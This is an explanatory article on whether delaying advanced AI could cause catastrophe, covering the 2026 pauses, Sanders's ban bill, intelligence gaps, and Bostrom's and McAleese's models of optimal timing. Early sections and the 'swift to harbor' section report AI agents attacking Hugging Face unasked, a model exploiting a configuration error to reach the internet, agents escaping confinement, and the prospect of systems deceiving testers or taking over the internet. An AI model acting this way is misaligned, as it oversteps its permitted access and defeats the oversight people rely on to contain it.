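# Could Delaying Advanced AI Cause a Catastrophe? Intelligence Gaps, Social Breakdown and Human Enhancement

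## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, legislators and researchers disagree about whether to slow the development of more capable systems. Those who want to slow down argue that nobody yet knows how to control a machine far more intelligent than people, and that extra time would let researchers work on the problem. A less familiar worry is that the delay could itself cause a catastrophe. A world that held AI back would still face wars, engineered diseases and rivalries between states, but without whatever help advanced AI might have given. It might also grow more unequal in intelligence. If some people, companies or governments kept becoming more capable while the rest did not, the gap between them could eventually break the institutions that limit conflict.

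Human enhancement means raising human ability, here mainly intelligence, beyond its ordinary range. It is one possible use of the time gained by delaying advanced AI. But if a machine is dangerous because it is much cleverer than everyone around it, a person much cleverer than everyone around her may be dangerous too, and it becomes hard to say why society should forbid one and encourage the other.

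### The calls and pauses of 2026

Earlier debates mostly concerned systems that did not yet exist. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts how existing models then began to misbehave on real computer networks. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack. Without being asked to, a swarm of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that it was deliberately slowing down. It had temporarily paused part of its training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

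On 12 September the head of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors and had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within days.

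The American and Chinese governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto.

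OpenAI stopped training again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During this pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their own confinement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this three weeks later in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

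A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) covers the bill, which went to committee and has not become law. HK01's Chinese-language article *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* noted that attention returned to it after Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. One of its sponsors, Representative Yassamin Ansari, asked her party to put the measures first on its agenda.

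In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next flagship model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before continuing. He also called for a mandatory waiting period before any company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the proposal as promising but thought the period too short. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans.

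### Slowdowns, pauses and bans

Slowdowns, pauses and bans are all delays, meaning deliberate postponements of more capable AI. In a slowdown, companies keep improving their models, but more slowly. In a pause, they stop but intend to start again. A ban stops them with no set end date. Any of the three may apply to one company, one country or the whole world.

The proposed ban targets superintelligence, which usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive field. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's definition also includes AI that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. HK01 lists warning signs that would bring a system under the ban, including unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Read literally, that list could cover existing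 models, including July's agents. The ban might therefore take effect well before superintelligence exists. The bill also calls for international agreements against superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

| Measure | Kind | Who must hold back | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Pause | One company, in part of its training | Two weeks | PYMNTS |
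| OpenAI, September 2026 | Pause | One company, with its most capable models | 11 days | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pause | One company, in one large training run; smaller research continues | At least six weeks | UA.News |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Slowdown | Leading companies in democracies, then other countries if they agree | No fixed term; he hopes for "an extra year or two" | Amodei |
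| Amodei's waiting period | Slowdown | Any leading company with a much stronger new model | 60 to 90 days at first | Lifland |
| Sanders's bill, temporary part | Pause | Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations | Until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules | The Standard |
| Sanders's bill, permanent part | Ban | Anyone developing superintelligence in the United States | No end | Tom's Guide |

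The length of a stop is a poor guide to the delay it produces. Eli Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, models the pace of AI development. In its model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei accepts that continuing research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. In the same model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on a generous assumption about how soon and how thoroughly the rule would apply. Still, the estimates suggest that the delays so far amount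 to days or weeks of lost progress. Lifland wants a delay of many years, which he thinks would require a deal with China because the American lead is far too short.

### Three kinds of intelligence gap

An intelligence gap is a large difference in problem-solving ability, whether from biology or from access to AI. One such gap could open between enhanced and unenhanced people. If genetic selection, drugs or devices raised intelligence substantially, and only some families or countries had them, enhanced people would have a built-in advantage in every job and office they held.

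Another gap could open between those who hold strong AI and everyone else. A company or state would gain its advantage from better machines rather than changed brains, and may lose it if a rival catches up or someone cuts off its supply of chips. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned of this gap in September, when he named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI progress could go very badly.

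His other danger, that humans would lose control of the future to AI, concerns the gap between machines and humans. Unlike the other gaps, this one puts every human on the losing side, including the machine's owners. Building good intentions into the machine may not close it. OpenAI grants that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals and conduct the people it affects would endorse, if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

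Delay can prevent some of these gaps or widen others, depending on who delays. An effective worldwide ban would prevent a gap between machines and humans from opening, while human enhancement continued. If one careful company pauses, its competitors are free to pull ahead, which can widen the gap among holders of AI within months. So people who agree that large gaps are dangerous may still draw opposite conclusions about delay, because they have different gaps in mind.

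### The gap argument in six steps

The gap argument holds that delaying AI leads to catastrophe through an intelligence gap. The version below is a reconstruction that combines points from several authors, some of whom favour restraint.

1. Governments or companies hold advanced AI back.
2. Intelligence becomes more unequal all the same, because enhancement reaches some people first or because some actors keep stronger AI than others.
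3. The gap grows large.
4. A large gap destabilises: a society, or a group of states, loses the institutions or balances of power that keep conflict within bounds.
5. The breakdown is catastrophic.
6. Developing AI would have prevented the breakdown, and at a lower risk.

The argument needs every step, and the second step contains two routes that run at very different speeds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how the AI route might work in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He points out that inspectors can monitor large stocks of computer chips far more easily than they can monitor research on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. As algorithms improve, a government that cheated on a long international pause could gain more each year from the same hidden chips. He also worries that restraint could give authoritarian regimes an advantage,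 or concentrate power in whoever enforces it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He considers the case for restraint in its ideal form quite strong, and his doubts are about how governments would carry it out.

The enhancement route is slow because embryos selected for high intelligence today will not be adults for about twenty years. A stop of eleven days or even two years would therefore have almost no effect through this route. Only a ban, or a slowdown on the scale that Lifland wants, lasts long enough for an enhanced generation to grow up. Anyone who uses the gap argument against the pauses of 2026 has to rely on unequal access to AI.

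The fifth step also needs to specify how severe a "catastrophic" outcome would be. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Other catastrophes may kill many people and still allow recovery. A civil war between enhanced and unenhanced citizens would be terrible, but someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction will not accept that risk to avoid the war. The gap argument is much stronger if the breakdown it predicts ends in something irreversible, such as a lasting tyranny.

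The sixth step depends on a comparison between two kinds of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Background risk, which Bostrom calls "state risk", is the chance of catastrophe each year from sources other than the arrival of superintelligence, and it accumulates for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Transition risk is the one-time chance of catastrophe when superintelligence arrives. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but the background risk keeps accumulating in the meantime. A defender of the gap argument therefore has to show that a growing gap adds more to the background risk than the delay takes off the transition risk, which is a stronger claim than that gaps are harmful.

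### One test for people and machines

The same-standard claim is that human enhancement and AI development should pass the same test of acceptable risk. It doesn't specify the test, and people can use it to argue for opposite policies. One could argue for stricter rules on enhancement, because if nobody may build a much more intelligent machine before proving it safe, nobody should produce much more intelligent people without similar proof. One could also argue for looser rules on AI, because nobody asks parents to prove that a gifted child will be harmless, and if society accepts that risk, it might accept a comparable one from machines. Existing law offers little guidance because it covers reproduction and medicine under one set of rules and software under another.

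OpenAI came close to making the claim in its November proposal. The company wants to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and it would let those limits rise "as human capabilities grow". Human enhancement would then allow more intelligent AI. If the abilities of an enhanced minority set the limits, they would rise for everyone, and the unenhanced majority would fall behind both the minority and the machines.

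Measurement is also difficult. OpenAI suggests perplexity as its main measure, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also doesn't explain how to convert perplexity into a distance above human intelligence, which a limit "relative to people" would need.

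### The main positions

Sanders and his co-sponsors want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, because he fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first and believes it can be safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that it can be safe, judges Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and thinks its strategy encourages others to race. OpenAI would keep building under an adjustable limit. Carlsmith wants governments to build the brakes now, so they can use them if the evidence worsens. Trump rejects a slowdown.

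The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) reverses the gap argument, raising the fear that rapid technological change will strain social institutions that are already fragile. McAleese lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could lower the risk from AI. He thinks humanity should delay advanced AI if another year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds to all other risks, and hurry if it does not.

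## The case that waiting leaves other dangers in place

Someone can favor hurrying AI without believing that superintelligence is safe, if they think the world is dangerous without it and that a well-behaved superintelligence would make the world much safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom suggests that such a system could advise on the likely consequences of large political decisions, help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Delay would leave humanity facing those threats with its present abilities for longer.

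McAleese goes further and argues that an aligned superintelligence, which by definition would pose no threat of its own, would be powerful enough to eliminate the remaining threats. Background risk would then stop accumulating. That may expect too much of intelligence, since preventing a nuclear war also requires governments to follow good advice. But even if a superintelligence could remove only half of the background risk, there would still be a case for hurrying, because each year of delay would expose people to risk that it could have removed.

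### How dangerous the wait would be

McAleese takes his figures for other dangers from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major source over a century. Ord puts the chance at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural hazards together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. These background risks add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point, about 300 times the yearly background risk. He thinks that if there were no dangers beyond these, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

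Future technologies add to the danger of waiting. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other man-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to the 10% he gives AI. McAleese classes them as transition risks, because each would rise sharply when its technology arrived. But for someone deciding how long to delay AI, they work like background risk, because a longer delay means humanity faces more of these technologies without a superintelligence's help.

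Part of the worry is that synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, whereas only a few states have ever controlled nuclear weapons. McAleese thinks that preventing such a catastrophe might take universal surveillance or far better global coordination, and that people may not manage this by themselves. Bostrom has compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck.

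This suggests building superintelligence before the other dangerous technologies arrive. People would then face only one dangerous transition without its help. In the opposite order, they would face all the others without that help, and AI afterwards. McAleese sees the attraction but points out that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather change the order by slowing the other technologies down while safety research continues, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This would make waiting less dangerous, but governments would have to restrain several technologies at once, and McAleese concedes that they may find this hard.

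A war that humanity survived could also undermine the delay. If the great powers fought, or merely came to distrust each other more, they would probably cooperate less on AI and compete harder to build it. The transition risk might then rise during the delay, even though governments had delayed AI to reduce it.

### A rule for waiting

McAleese's comparison between one year's added risk and one year's safety progress leads to an exact rule. Suppose the background risk is s a year, and the transition risk would be a(t) if superintelligence arrived t years from now. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the arrival, so its chance of success is

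P(t) = e^(−st) × (1 − a(t))

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and it shrinks by a fraction s each year. The second is the chance of surviving the arrival, and it grows as safety research lowers a(t). The product rises as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first one shrinks, so waiting is worthwhile while

(yearly fall in a) ÷ (1 − a) > s

The best time to stop waiting is when the two sides are equal. Bostrom describes this in a footnote as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Strictly speaking, s should include only dangers that superintelligence would remove, since the others continue either way.

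Suppose, purely for illustration, that the transition risk is 10% today and falls by half a percentage point a year. Another year of research then raises the chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional gain of about 0.56%. That gain justifies waiting if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but not if it is 1%.

So far the rule leaves out any danger caused by the delay itself. If holding AI back creates danger, for instance by widening an intelligence gap until institutions fail, we add that danger as a term, d, and the yearly gain must exceed s + d.

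| Background risk, s | Danger from the delay, d | Survival if AI arrives now | Survival after waiting one year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 90.0% | 90.4% | Wait |
| 1% | 0 | 90.0% | 89.6% | Do not wait |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 90.0% | 90.1% | Wait |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 90.0% | 89.9% | Do not wait |

With a background risk of 0.1%, the delay would have to add about 0.46% a year before waiting became a mistake. A smaller added risk still matters, because it shortens the best wait. Suppose research removes about 5% of the remaining transition risk each year, so that progress slows as the risk falls. If the delay adds no danger, the best wait under the rule is about 33 years, which brings the transition risk down to 2%. If the delay adds 0.3% a year, the best wait is only six years, which leaves a transition risk of more than 7%. The gap argument could therefore be a good reason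 to keep a delay short, even if it doesn't justify ruling one out.

By McAleese's own figures, waiting is much safer. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Lowering that risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. Ord's 8% estimate for future technologies, spread evenly over a century, comes to less than 0.1% a year. Waiting would still be safer even if alignment research progressed ten times more slowly than McAleese supposes.

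McAleese is more cautious than he needs to be, given his numbers. He notes that the total risks from AI and from the other technologies are similar, and concludes that hurrying might reduce overall risk if the others turned out to be larger or were growing. But a danger can be large over a century and still accumulate too slowly to justify haste this year. A better reason for doubt is that Ord's dangers may not be spread evenly over time. If most of the risk from engineered pandemics falls within the next decade or two, s could be several times higher during the very years of a delay. All these figures are also informed guesses, and nobody has measured how fast alignment research lowers the transition risk or shown that it lowers it at all.

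### Counting ordinary deaths

Under the waiting rule, only humanity's survival matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead counts the years of life that people already alive can expect. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, and it leaves out anyone who might be born later. He adopts it as one way of looking at the problem and leaves the others for future work.

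On this view, everyone is already in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but each day of waiting carries a small chance of death.

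His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life as long as

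(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put it at 33%. And it marks only the point at which expected lifespan stops rising. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

A choice between launching now and never leaves out launching later, which is what most supporters of a pause want. Bostrom's next model includes that option and closely resembles the waiting rule. The main difference is that it replaces the yearly chance of humanity dying out with the yearly chance of an average person dying, which he sets at 2.5%. In the illustration above, research improved the odds by 0.56% a year, which is well above a background risk of 0.1% but far below 2.5%. Someone who cares only about people now alive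 would therefore launch immediately, while someone with the same beliefs about AI who cares only about humanity's survival might wait for decades.

The 2.5% yearly risk of death probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom chose it because a constant risk of that size gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes, although their death rate would rise as they aged.

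Later versions add more realistic preferences. In one, people care less about distant years, regard life after superintelligence as twice as good, and value each additional year somewhat less as their lives get longer. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waiting times under these assumptions, and the table shows a selection.

| Share of AI risk that research removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
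|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk is high, the longest finite waits make sense if research makes slow but steady progress. If research works quickly, a short wait achieves most of what a long one would, and if it achieves nothing, waiting is pointless and the only question is whether to launch at all. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that research removes a tenth of it each year should wait more than eight years, even if they give no weight to future generations. The paper therefore supports a quick launch less than the 97% suggests.

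### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Until then, they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test the real system, correct it and use it to speed up their own research. He expects weeks or months of rapid progress, then about a year of somewhat slower gains, then steadily diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

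The advice depends on that burst of progress. If a dangerous system could deceive its testers or escape from them, the period just after its creation might be the worst time to discover a problem. Bostrom's model doesn't include this danger before launch, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that it should. In those incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test and later found ways out of their confinement.

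Another version of the model includes safety tests. The developer doesn't know at first how dangerous the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

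People who agreed about the risks would still disagree about when to launch advanced AI. The old and the ill have less time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people would. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, therefore shortens the best delay. He leaves aside whether those people would receive the treatments. If only rich countries or the owners of AI got the extra centuries of life, this part of the argument would fail.

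*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* provides little direct support for the gap argument. The main harm it attributes to delay is ordinary death from ageing and disease, which would go on even in a peaceful and perfectly equal society. Social breakdown enters the models only indirectly, in a variant where the death rate doubles once AGI becomes possible, for example because near-AGI systems have spread biological weapons or set off a war. This shortens the best pause by a fairly modest amount. In the discussion that followed the paper, Bostrom added that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a "global breakdown of order" would be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. He did not estimate how much a delay would raise the chance of any of them.

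He does warn that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive research to less scrupulous developers, or exempt the military and so push AI towards weapons and secrecy. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause by using some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

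### Objections from Häggström and forum readers

Häggström has written about the risks of advanced AI for a decade and counts Bostrom among his main influences, but in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) he calls the policy reckless. One of his complaints is that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He predicts that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking for a thousand-year life, would react with disbelief at the question rather than name a figure of 95% or even 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would accept the bargain.

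Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and building advanced AI would be like operating on everyone alive. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though he would not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He thinks Bostrom avoids responsibility for the paper's conclusions by saying that it examines only one perspective, and he dreads policymakers taking the paper literally.

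Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers on LessWrong, an online forum where he had posted the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it might form part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Another reader, Jan Kulveit, complained that the analysis left out ordinary wishes, such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He also said that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand that nobody launch without consent.

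Bostrom and a critic then debated whether governments care about people not yet born. The critic noted that states plan decades or centuries ahead on climate policy and nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that states spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to later ones. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is content.

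Another reader's calculation shows how much this difference matters. Using Bostrom's basic timing model, he supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the purely self-interested launch date is eight months away and offers an average of 1,120 years of life. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The launch date moved back by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. The reader acknowledges that the method is crude, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of what future lives are worth. (He also found a mistake in the table, which gives one waiting time as 14.3 years when the formula gives 31.4.) Still, the calculation suggests that Bostrom's case for a very early launch depends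 on people caring almost nothing about later generations.

Other readers criticised the alternatives Bostrom compares. One thought that death for everyone was not the worst outcome, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might keep the rest of humanity in permanent servitude. Another asked why the main models include no probability of a cure for ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a cure would make longer waits reasonable. He calculates that if people could be confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years on AI safety with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at present rates. He therefore encouraged work on longevity medicine, though he noted that progress has been slow.

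### The cost of never building it

A different argument against holding AI back forever concerns future generations, whom *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out. Longtermists believe that the effects of present choices on the far future matter most, because far more people may live then than now. For them, human extinction would be a disaster chiefly because of the future it would prevent. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* also counts a permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. If humanity cannot realise most of its potential without superintelligence, a permanent ban would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it.

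The waiting rule leads to a similar conclusion. At a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has only an even chance of lasting about 700 years. If only superintelligence can lower that risk, any gamble on it with some chance of success eventually becomes better than refusing forever. But better institutions, defences against pandemics or settlements on other planets might also lower the risk, and a civilisation that had them could be much more patient.

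None of this is a strong argument against a delay of years. A longtermist who expects humanity to last for millions of years loses almost nothing if the best part starts a decade late. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they reduced existential risk. Someone who takes that view seriously should therefore be much more willing to wait than his 2026 models imply, provided the delay eventually ends.

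Bostrom describes how a moratorium could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge could decide that it was still too soon. If they were always fairly young and healthy, they would always have personal reasons to wait a little longer. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an earlier commentary on his fear that AGI might never arrive, puts the chance of humanity holding it off indefinitely at between 1% and 10%. This assumes that AGI is not too difficult to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades.

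Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent can outweigh its benefit. In the earlier illustration, the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by half a point a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years would raise humanity's chance of success from 90% to about 94%. But if a permanent delay were as bad as extinction, waiting would be the worse choice if the delay had more than about a 4% chance of becoming permanent.

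The second "if" is doubtful. People living under a permanent ban could still have good lives, and later generations could decide to lift it. One forum reader argued that a political order without superintelligence, even a totalitarian one, would probably collapse eventually, giving humanity another chance. Humanity would have no other chance after extinction. A later Congress could repeal the ban in Sanders's bill. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, though their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration.

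The kind of delay matters as well as its length. A leading company that pauses alone is unlikely to stop AI forever, but Bostrom estimates that any lead is currently only a few months long. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could give researchers decades, but it is also the kind of delay most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

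## The case that a delay would itself destabilise

Delaying AI could create new dangers, which the waiting rule counts as d. Their size would depend on who stops and whether anyone can check that they have. A 2025 exchange on LessWrong covers several of these dangers in discussing the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). The ban would prohibit developing more capable AI and publishing research on it.

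The exchange began with a post, *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, addressed to people who put the chance of an existential disaster between 10% and 90%. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain has little to lose if a ban goes wrong, but someone who puts the chance at 30% could end up facing worse odds. The post warns that companies might race harder before the ban, a secret laboratory might win, and safety research might suffer. Another forum user replied to each point in detail.

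### A rush before the ban

Governments would need months or years to agree on a worldwide ban, and AI companies would see it coming. Some might fear a ban as much as losing to a competitor, and rush to finish their strongest models before it took effect. They might then skip safety work they would otherwise have done, so the ban would begin in a more dangerous world than the one in which governments proposed it.

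The respondent doubts that a ban would create this recklessness. A company has the same motive to hurry whenever it thinks a rival is about to win. The prospect of a ban might make it act sooner, but that could be an improvement, because today's systems are weaker than next year's. Companies might also behave better under the threat of a ban, since a good safety record would help them argue that a ban is unnecessary. The respondent's best guess is that this calming effect would be stronger, though they admit the balance is unclear.

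Neither of them has much evidence. Anthropic postponed a large training run, rather than rushing it, a few weeks after the November elections drew attention back to Sanders's bill. But Trump rejects a slowdown and could veto the bill, so companies had little reason to expect a ban soon. The details of a ban would also matter, because companies would gain much more from rushing if they could keep using whatever they had finished by the starting date than if the limits applied equally to finished systems.

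### Secret projects

The LessWrong post raises the concern that a ban might stop the developers who obey it and let an underground laboratory win the race. The respondent says a ban makes a secret project less likely to exist, because chips, money and staff become harder to obtain. The respondent also says a badly enforced ban may still make such a project more likely to win, because its strongest competitors have stopped. Better enforcement reduces the resources a secret project can gather.

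The disagreement is largely about how hard superintelligence is to build. The respondent expects it to need enormous resources, which governments can find and control. The post's writer expects it to be fairly easy, and fears that small groups could build it from language models already available for download. In that case, a ban would favour secretive people willing to break rules, who are the least suited to building it. The writer also thinks that experts disagree so sharply about AI safety that some would rebel against a ban on principle.

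Carlsmith, whose employer Anthropic would itself have to obey such limits, estimates how quickly a secret project could catch up. He uses research by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stops completely and a secret project has a fraction f of the leader's computing power, the project draws level after

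T = 8 × log₂(1/f) months

Carlsmith gives a result of a little over two years for a fraction of 10% and about four and a half years for 1%. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and the table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range.

| Secret project's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
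|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 4% | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A secret project may realistically have 4% of the leading developer's computing power if inspections work well. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 under Plan A, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan's supporters estimate that about 99% of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, as Rodriguez and Cox report. If one secret project controlled the remaining 1%, and the leading developer had a quarter of the world's total, the project would have 4% of the leader's computing power and would catch up in about three years.

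Progress might be slower than this during a ban because fewer people would work on AI, with fewer chips for experiments. But it might be faster if AI automated the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of maintaining a ban for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts that they could do so for decades. He compares the problem to the treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for many years with a huge secret programme that nobody could inspect.

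A secret project could catch up with the leading projects more easily during a complete stop than during a slowdown, when the leaders would still be advancing. Plan A allows open projects to continue under inspection, and its supporters think that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that AI companies already develop their models largely in secret, so covert projects are a danger even without a treaty.

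A secret project might also be unusually unsafe. The LessWrong post points out that safety and capability research overlap, so a ban on publication could slow both and keep safety discoveries from the one laboratory still building. According to the reply, only work on areas such as architecture, algorithms and hardware would normally need to be secret, and states have long run whole fields of classified science. Classification would let approved researchers continue, but an outlaw laboratory would have no access to the classified results.

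### Countries that do not join

A country outside the agreement has no need to hide its AI development. If the United States slowed down alone, China could overtake it, and vice versa. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a security company, compared the situation to the nuclear arms race and said that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow too.

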